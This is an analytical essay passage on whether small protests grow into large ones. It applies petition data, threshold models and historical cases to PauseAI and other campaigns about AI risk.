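No study that includes failed movements seems to have measured how long protest movements take to get from founding to mass participation. The closest study, *A Nation of Organizers* (Skocpol, Ganz and Munson, 2000), covers American associations more generally. It used data on the 58 voluntary groups, excluding churches and political parties, that ever enrolled at least 1% of American adults (or of men or women, for groups that admitted only one sex). These included moral crusades, trade unions, veterans' groups and fraternal orders such as the Odd Fellows.

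Some of these groups grew slowly. Twelve of the 58 passed the 1% mark only after 1940, and seven of those twelve were founded before 1940. Five of the seven were founded before 1920, so they took at least two decades to reach it. At least 9% of the 58 therefore grew very slowly by the standards of recent protest movements. Others rose and declined within a few years.

Of the 46 groups that passed the mark before the 1940s, 28 set out to be national from the start, while only six began as a combination of existing groups. The founders' national ambition may have helped, but nobody can tell without data on the groups that disappeared, most of which may have been just as ambitious.

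Skocpol and colleagues warn that studying only very large associations would bias their findings. They would have liked to sample from a list of all membership groups of every size, past and present, but no such list exists, so they used old city directories to bring in smaller groups. Their data on the 58 giants show that a group can wait a long time before it becomes very large, but not how many groups waited just as long and stayed small.

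### Petitions, with the failures left in

Signing an online petition demands much less than marching, but researchers can record every petition from the beginning. Hale, Margetts and Yasseri (2013), in *Petition Growth and Success Rates on the UK No. 10 Downing Street*, collected daily signature counts for 8,326 petitions to the British government between February 2009 and March 2011. The government promised an official response to any petition with at least 500 signatures, and 534 petitions reached that number.

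The median successful petition reached 500 signatures in two days, and 230 got there on the day they launched. Only 31 took more than 30 days, and only five took more than four months. From these counts we can work out the chance that a petition still short of 500 signatures would eventually reach that number.

| Time since launch | Petitions still below 500 | Later successes | Chance of success |
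|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 8,326 | 534 | 6.4% |
| After the first day | 8,096 | 304 | 3.8% |
| After 30 days | 7,823 | 31 | 0.4% |
| After four months | 7,797 | 5 | 0.06% |

The true chances were slightly higher, because some petitions were still open when the data ended. Many of those below the target had also stopped collecting signatures. The median petition stopped growing after 27 days, so roughly half were inactive by day 30. Leaving out the inactive petitions would about double the 0.4%, but even those still growing would have a far lower chance of reaching the target than a petition had at launch.

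A higher target didn't make the start less important. *Rapid rise and decay in petition signing* (2013) covers 19,789 petitions on the government's next website, where only 4% received 1,000 signatures. Petitions that had 100,000 signatures after three months had collected an average of 3,000 in their first ten hours.

Early growth is a better sign than no growth, but it can still mislead. *The Message or the Messenger?* (2017) compares 59 successful online petitions with 3,623 unsuccessful ones. Of the successful petitions, 68% gained more signatures on their second day than on their first, compared with 38% of the others. Because far more petitions failed than succeeded, those percentages represent about 40 successes and 1,377 failures. A petition that grew on its second day therefore had less than a 3% chance of success, compared with 1.6% for all the petitions together. Similarly, PauseAI's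 rising turnout should make us more optimistic than flat turnout would, but plenty of groups may grow for a while and then stop.

The same study infers that successful petitions spread more easily from person to person, and contrasts this with the view that the largest successes were simply luckier. If movements also differ in this way, how long one stays small is partly evidence of how easily it spreads. The steep fall in the British petitions' chances is consistent with such differences, but it could also have happened if all petitions had started equal and people had lost interest in older ones.

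These percentages cannot be applied directly to protest movements. Signing a petition takes a minute, and the British petitions closed after a year by default. A movement can last for decades, replace its leaders or try a new tactic. Rising Up! became a different kind of campaign after two years of little success, while a weak petition has no full-time organisers to improve it. Late success is therefore probably more common among movements than among petitions, but nobody knows how much more common, or which month in a movement's life would correspond to a petition's thirtieth day.

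### What would replace the invented numbers

To replace the figures 5, 5 and 90, researchers would need a list that includes groups from their founding, with each group's largest crowd every year and the date it disbanded, if it did. The Crowd Counting Consortium's catalogue could supply some of this for the United States since 2017, but it would miss groups that never held a public protest.

With such a list, the calculation is simple. For each year of a group's life, divide the number of breakouts in that year by the number of groups that were active and still small when the year began. Call the results h1, h2, h3 and so on. The chance that a group which keeps going is still small after three years is

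(1 − h1) × (1 − h2) × (1 − h3)

and the later values of h give its prospects from then on. Medical researchers use the same method to estimate how long patients survive when some are still alive at the end of a study. It can use PauseAI's record without calling the group a success or a failure. PauseAI would count as a group that had gone 42 months without a breakout, and would then drop out of the calculation because its later years haven't happened yet.

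If researchers found 95 groups that were still small after three years, and five of them later grew, the true chance that such a group will grow could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 12%. Narrowing that range to a few percentage points would take a list of several hundred small groups, most of which would never have made the news.

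## Whether small protests lead to large ones

People who argue about PauseAI's prospects rely on theories of how protests grow and on cases they remember. If large protests grow out of small ones, an organiser with 30 supporters should keep calling them onto the street. Otherwise, the organiser might do better to seek press coverage or prepare for a trigger event.

### The dispute on LessWrong

In February 2025 Thane Ruthenis published *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better* on LessWrong, a forum whose members have long discussed the dangers of AI. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival.) Ruthenis thought most researchers and officials had already made up their minds and that campaigners should inform the general public instead, but considered PauseAI's protests premature. A protest shows people how many others share their concern,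 which makes the next one bigger. Ruthenis argued that most people had no opinion about AI yet, so a protest would show little shared concern, and many would first hear about the danger from what looked like a fringe group.

Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, replied that "small protests are the only way to get to big protests". Another commenter offered counterexamples from a chatbot, including the Hong Kong protests of 2019 and the George Floyd protests of 2020. Hong Kong is a poor counterexample because smaller marches came first. Organisers counted about 12,000 people at one in March and 130,000 at another in April, before the million they claimed in June. Elmore then narrowed her claim to say that movements very rarely begin with huge protests and that some organising nearly always comes first.

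The most detailed objection came from someone who had taken part in protests over internet freedom and a new railway station in Germany. This sceptic remembered no long series of small protests before the large ones, and thought that wide media coverage and online discussion usually come first. On this view, a movement that hasn't grown substantially for many months is unlikely to do so later, and there is little benefit in founding one early. The sceptic wasn't sure of this and accepted that large protests have cultural preconditions, but doubted that these usually include years of small protests.

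Another commenter valued PauseAI because, if an incident suddenly made people worry about AI, an existing organisation could turn that worry into protest. The commenter's example was the Fukushima nuclear accident of March 2011, after which Germany's strong environmental movement brought out large crowds while almost nothing happened in other countries.

Elmore later said the word "only" had been imprecise. Everyone in the thread seems to have agreed that large protests need some groundwork. They still disagreed about whether it has to include small public protests, and whether years of such protests without growth are a bad sign.

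### SOPA, Stuttgart 21 and Fukushima

The Stop Online Piracy Act was an American bill against copyright infringement that many internet companies and users regarded as censorship. On 18 January 2012, at least 115,000 websites, including Wikipedia, blocked access to their pages in protest. Congress shelved the bill almost at once. The bill was less than three months old, so the campaign fits the sceptic's account of fast growth without years of small protests.

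The blackout still took preparation. An organiser writing in Techdirt (2022) describes spending weeks building consensus among Wikipedia's volunteers. Dash (2012), in *The history and future of web protest*, partly credits earlier campaigns for open government. A smaller online protest, American Censorship Day, had also taken place in November 2011. But a website's owners can reach millions of visitors with one decision, so the blackout is weak evidence about how marches grow.

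The protests against Stuttgart 21, a plan to replace the city's main railway station with an underground one, fit the sceptic's account less well. The plan dates from 1994, and in 2007 opponents collected about 67,000 signatures for a local referendum. Weekly Monday demonstrations began in autumn 2009 with a handful of people. By the following summer, when demolition began, the protests were drawing tens of thousands. On 30 September 2010 police used water cannon against protesters. The next day 50,000 people marched by the police count, or 100,000 by the organisers'.

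Small protests therefore came before the large ones, although for less than a year. Someone who joined in the summer of 2010 could easily have missed them. Most members of a fast-growing movement join after the growth has started, so participants' memories are not a reliable way to judge how long it was small.

Fukushima supports the argument for a standing organisation, but the German anti-nuclear movement was already very large. In April 2010, almost a year before the accident, organisers counted about 120,000 people in a human chain between two German nuclear plants. The day after the tsunami hit Fukushima, about 60,000 people formed another chain, planned before the accident, from a nuclear plant to Stuttgart. Two weeks later, organisers counted 250,000 people in four cities, about twice the number at the 2010 chain. We can infer little from a large movement's growth about what a trigger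 event would do for a group that can bring out a few hundred people.

The claim that almost nothing happened elsewhere is also false. In Japan itself, weekly protests outside the prime minister's residence began in March 2012 with about 300 people. By the end of June, as the government prepared to restart two reactors, the police estimated the crowd at about 17,000 and the organisers at 200,000. Even by the police figure, attendance rose more than fiftyfold in three months. Of the three cases, this one probably supports Elmore best, though the Japanese protesters were campaigning on a disaster that everyone in the country already knew about.

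### One hundred people in a square

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter offered a simple explanation of why some crowds grow and others don't. In his model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must already be taking part before that person joins. Someone with a threshold of 0 will start alone, while someone who fears arrest or embarrassment may wait for 80 others.

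Granovetter imagines 100 people in a square, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts. The person with threshold 1 joins because one person is already taking part, and the person with threshold 2 joins because two are. This continues until all 100 are taking part.

If one person's threshold were 2 instead of 1, the first person would still start, but nobody else would join a crowd of one, so the protest would end with a single participant. The two groups are almost identical, and a survey would find the same opinions in both. But a reporter would describe the first group as a crowd of radicals and the second as one eccentric whom everybody else ignored.

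In general, let r(t) be the share of people taking part at step t, and F(x) the share whose threshold is x or lower. Then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

and growth stops when r(t + 1) equals r(t). Granovetter also tried thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25. When they were tightly bunched, only about six of the 100 people ended up taking part. When the standard deviation passed roughly 12.2, the number jumped to nearly 100. The average person was no keener than before, but there were now enough very keen people to get the others started.

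Ruthenis uses much the same model for a series of protests, in which each person looks at the turnout of the previous protest. If 100 people have thresholds from 0 to 99, one each, then one person comes to the first protest, two to the second and 100 to the hundredth. On these assumptions, small protests are the only way to large ones. But if nobody has a threshold of 1, the lone protester can come back every week for years without attracting anyone. The model therefore allows for both Elmore's steady growth and the sceptic's movement that never grows, and an observer who sees one protester can't tell which of the two they are seeing.

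Personal ties can close such a gap. In another of Granovetter's examples, a man will join once half the crowd has, but only 48 of 100 people have joined. He knows 20 of the 100, and 15 of those have joined. If friends influence him twice as much as strangers, the share he perceives is 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, so he joins too. This may be partly why school classes were so useful to Fridays for Future.

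#### Does it help to keep trying?

Granovetter also considers crowds of 100 drawn at random from a city in which thresholds are evenly spread. About 37% of these crowds contain nobody willing to start. Another 14% contain one such person but nobody with a threshold of 1, who would join after seeing one person protest. Half the crowds therefore produce at most one participant, even though the spread of thresholds in the city is the same each time. If each gathering has a 10% chance of becoming large, ten gatherings have a 65% chance of producing at least one large protest.

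This is a good argument for holding many small protests, provided each one draws different people. If the same 30 supporters come every time, ten protests are closer to one attempt than to ten.

It also assumes that the group has a chance at all. Suppose a new group is equally likely to have a 10% chance of taking off at each protest or no chance whatsoever. After ten small protests, the probability that it can take off is

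0.5 × 0.9^10 / (0.5 × 0.9^10 + 0.5) ≈ 26%

After 20 it is 11%. The numbers are invented, but they show how Elmore can be right that every protest is another chance, and the sceptic can also be right to lose confidence after each one that stays small.

A later version of the model gives more reason to wait for a small protest to grow. In Granovetter's model, people follow their thresholds exactly. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) let people occasionally join before their threshold is reached or hold back after it is. In simulations at the critical point of Granovetter's bell curve, only a quarter of the groups of 100 reached nearly full participation when people followed their thresholds exactly. With an average error rate of about 3%, participation approached 100% within 25 rounds, because someone eventually joined early and filled the gap in thresholds.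 Groups of 1,000 needed only about ten rounds, while groups of ten remained unpredictable.

The people in these simulations were already fairly willing to act, and in every round they all knew how many others were taking part. Most Londoners never see a PauseAI protest or learn how many people came, so they have probably been through far fewer rounds than there have been protests.

### Hidden support and missing support

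In Granovetter's model, people wait for others to act. *Sparks and prairie fires*, by the economist Timur Kuran (1989), argues that people who dislike their government also tend to hide their dislike while the opposition looks weak. The government then seems to have more support than it does, and a slight increase in visible opposition, caused by something trivial, can bring it down. Revolutions surprise even their participants because nobody could see how many others were ready to act.

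This could make a small protest very valuable. If many people are privately worried about AI but think their friends would laugh at them, a few hundred ordinary marchers might persuade them to speak up. Kuran was writing about fear of the state, though, and a worried Londoner risks little more than embarrassment. Ruthenis's objection also applies. If most people have no opinion about advanced AI, a protest has no hidden support to reveal.

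Polls can help distinguish hidden support from missing support. If people hide their worries, more should express them in an anonymous questionnaire than in front of neighbours. If they have no settled view, their answers should change with the wording of the question. Ruthenis cites polls in which Americans of both parties call AI a threat to humanity's survival when someone draws their attention to it, but thinks most are unaware of what has been happening. Both problems can exist at once. Protests may help when support is hidden, but when it is missing, people need news coverage, books or conversations.

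### Moyer's stages and the Englers' whirlwind

Activists have their own theories about long periods of little growth. The best known is the Movement Action Plan by Bill Moyer, an American organiser who had worked in the civil rights and anti-nuclear movements. Moyer divided a successful movement's life into eight stages:

1. The problem exists, but most people don't notice it.
2. Campaigners show that official institutions are failing to deal with it.
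3. Conditions ripen as more people become affected and local groups form.
4. A trigger event makes the issue public and the movement takes off.
5. Many activists believe they have failed because the early excitement fades without a victory.
6. The movement gradually wins over the majority.
7. It achieves its aims.
8. It defends and extends them.

On this account, it is normal for a movement to stay small for several years, since the first three stages can take a long time. The groups formed in the third stage allow the movement to use the trigger event in the fourth.

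Mark Engler and Paul Engler (one of Momentum's developers) describe something similar to Moyer's take-off, which they call the "moment of the whirlwind". *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, a 2026 appeal for funds by PauseAI members da Rui and Fournes, describes this moment as a sudden surge of participation far beyond a movement's usual supporters. The surge briefly makes politically impossible things achievable, but only for a movement that is ready.

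PauseAI's strategy depends heavily on this idea. Da Rui and Fournes argue that a movement must build the capacity to use such a moment before it arrives, and that PauseAI has built some of it in more than 15 countries on under $600,000 since 2023. Using Moyer's four roles for activists, they describe PauseAI as a "change agent" that organises the public, rather than a "rebel" that forces an issue onto the agenda through defiance. They say PauseAI uses protests mainly to show politicians how many voters care, so even a protest that recruits nobody could be useful.

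Moyer and the Englers based their theories on long experience of campaigning, but neither theory helps much in predicting whether a particular group will grow. Moyer's stages describe successful movements and have no fixed lengths, so a group that has been small for ten years can conclude that it is in stage two, and one that is falling apart can conclude that it has reached stage five. Survivorship bias also makes the growth of Extinction Rebellion and Sunrise weak evidence for Momentum, whose methods both groups used.

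### The sit-ins of 1960 and the Leipzig demonstrations

On 1 February 1960, four black students sat down at a whites-only lunch counter in Greensboro, North Carolina, and refused to leave. About 25 came the next day and several hundred later that week. By April students had held sit-ins in dozens of Southern cities.

Kenneth Andrews and Michael Biggs studied how the sit-ins spread in *The Dynamics of Protest Diffusion* (2006). Earlier researchers had concentrated on a few large cities with sit-ins. Andrews and Biggs compared cities that had sit-ins with the larger number that did not. They used event-history analysis, which estimates the chance that a city without a sit-in will have its first one at a given time. This let them compare movement organisations, personal ties between cities and the news as ways the protests might have spread.

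"The Dynamics of Protest Diffusion", a study of the 1960 sit-ins in the American South, found that news media were crucial in telling people about protests elsewhere. It found little evidence that the sit-ins spread through social ties between cities. Movement organisations also mattered, but a core of activists mattered more than a large membership. Sit-ins were also more likely in cities with many college students and where black adults had more resources and independence.

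The finding about news supports the sceptic, and the finding about activists supports those who want an organisation in place before protests begin. Elmore could reply that the news was about a protest by four people. But small protests were not enough, because activists had held sit-ins in Wichita and Oklahoma City in 1958 without starting a wave across the South. The study covers what happened after the wave began, so it can't explain why the Greensboro protest started one when the earlier sit-ins had not.

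In Leipzig, East Germany's second-largest city, a small regular gathering grew into a mass protest. St Nicholas Church had held prayers for peace on Mondays since 1982. In September 1989, when thousands of East Germans were leaving the country through Hungary, people began to demonstrate after the prayers. Widely quoted estimates put the crowd at 5,000 to 8,000 on 25 September, 70,000 on 9 October and around 300,000 by the end of October. Between 25 September and 9 October, it doubled about every four days. The Berlin Wall opened on 9 November.

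Susanne Lohmann's *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* (1994) analyses turnout at these demonstrations from 1989 to 1991. In Lohmann's model, people know how unhappy they are with the government but not how many others feel the same. They learn this from whether each protest is larger than they expected and from who attends. A crowd of apparently ordinary people tells them much more than the presence of known dissidents, who would have come anyway.

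The Leipzig protests are therefore evidence for protesting regularly, since people could compare each Monday's crowd with the last. They are weaker evidence for it when a group's turnout stays flat. If the same thirty people gather outside an AI company's office each time, passers-by learn only that the usual protesters are still there. A third protest of the same size might even persuade some people that the cause has little support.

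The prayer gatherings in Leipzig had stayed small for seven years, but they were not a protest campaign trying to recruit a crowd. Measured from the demonstrations of September 1989, growth took only weeks, so the case doesn't clearly contradict the sceptic's rule about movements that don't grow for many months.

### One march of 100,000, or many smaller ones?

In 2026 some campaigners tried to avoid small protests altogether. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), asks people to pledge to march in Washington for a treaty banning superintelligence. MIRI will call the march only if 100,000 people sign. The site's *March to Stop Superintelligence* page explains that large marches can be powerful, but small ones can send the wrong message.

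In Granovetter's terms, the pledge lets someone with a threshold of many thousands commit before those thousands appear on the street. But a counter on a website can also look discouraging. The page had 711 pledges around February 2026, when its designer, who posts as Raemon, promoted it on LessWrong in *Conditional Kickstarter for the “Don’t Build It” March*. Raemon hoped to pass 1,000 so that visitors would start to think the march might happen. By the end of May the total was 1,056. At that pace of roughly 100 a month, reaching 100,000 would take about 80 years, so the plan depends on a sudden jump in pledges.

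Commenters repeated much of the earlier dispute. One proposed starting with a march of 10,000 people in San Francisco, arguing that it would get into the news and encourage more people to join the next one. The commenter cited Moscow in 2011, where by their figures a rally of 50,000 to 100,000 people led to one about twice as large. Raemon pointed out that the Moscow protests had started with far more than 10,000 people. Raemon also expected a march of 10,000 to take about as much work as one of 100,000, because both would need support from far outside the AI safety community. Raemon thought people would tire of repeated requests, but agreed that movements more commonly build up through smaller protests.

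The American walkout of October 2026 tried to use other movements' networks. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 18 partners, including the Women's March, the Sunrise Movement and National Nurses United, but the walkout drew only about two dozen people in San Francisco. Unless other cities did much better, the partners may have done little beyond lending their names, or their members may not have cared enough about AI to leave work on a Tuesday.

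### What each view predicts after several small years

| View | What should happen | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Small protests build large ones (Elmore) | Turnout rises over a series of protests, and earlier participants bring newcomers | Regular protests stay flat, while large ones appear in places that had none |
| Growth comes early or not at all (the sceptic) | Most groups that have been flat for many months stay flat | Many such groups later grow |
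| An organisation can use a trigger event | Turnout stays low until a shock, then rises most where a group already exists | After a shock, places with and without a group respond equally |
| Awareness has to come first (Ruthenis) | Protests grow only after public concern has risen | Protests grow while few people know about the issue |

The AI protests since the exchange are a limited test. Those in San Francisco have stayed small, as the sceptic predicted. London's were also small at first and changed little in size, but they grew in 2026.

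Both cities had years of small protests, so the protests alone can't explain why only London's grew. London also had a partner organisation, a director who had started working on the protests nearly full-time, and heavy press coverage in September 2026. London's growth counts against the sceptic's claim that flat movements seldom start growing, but it fits the sceptic's claim that media coverage comes first. It also fits the argument for having an organisation ready.

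Surveys at the next AI marches, like those of the school strikers, could help separate these explanations. The results would support Elmore if most newcomers came with someone from an earlier march, and the sceptic if most had first read about the issue in the news and knew nobody there. The surveys would need to cover several marches, since people drawn to one by a headline may bring their friends to the next.

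To test whether a standing organisation increases turnout, researchers could compare protests in towns with and without an active PauseAI group after the next trigger event. The towns would need similar levels of concern and similar numbers of students and AI researchers. Otherwise, a larger turnout in towns with a group might only reflect existing concern, because groups tend to form where people are already worried. Researchers would have to survey concern before the event, while most of the groups are still small.
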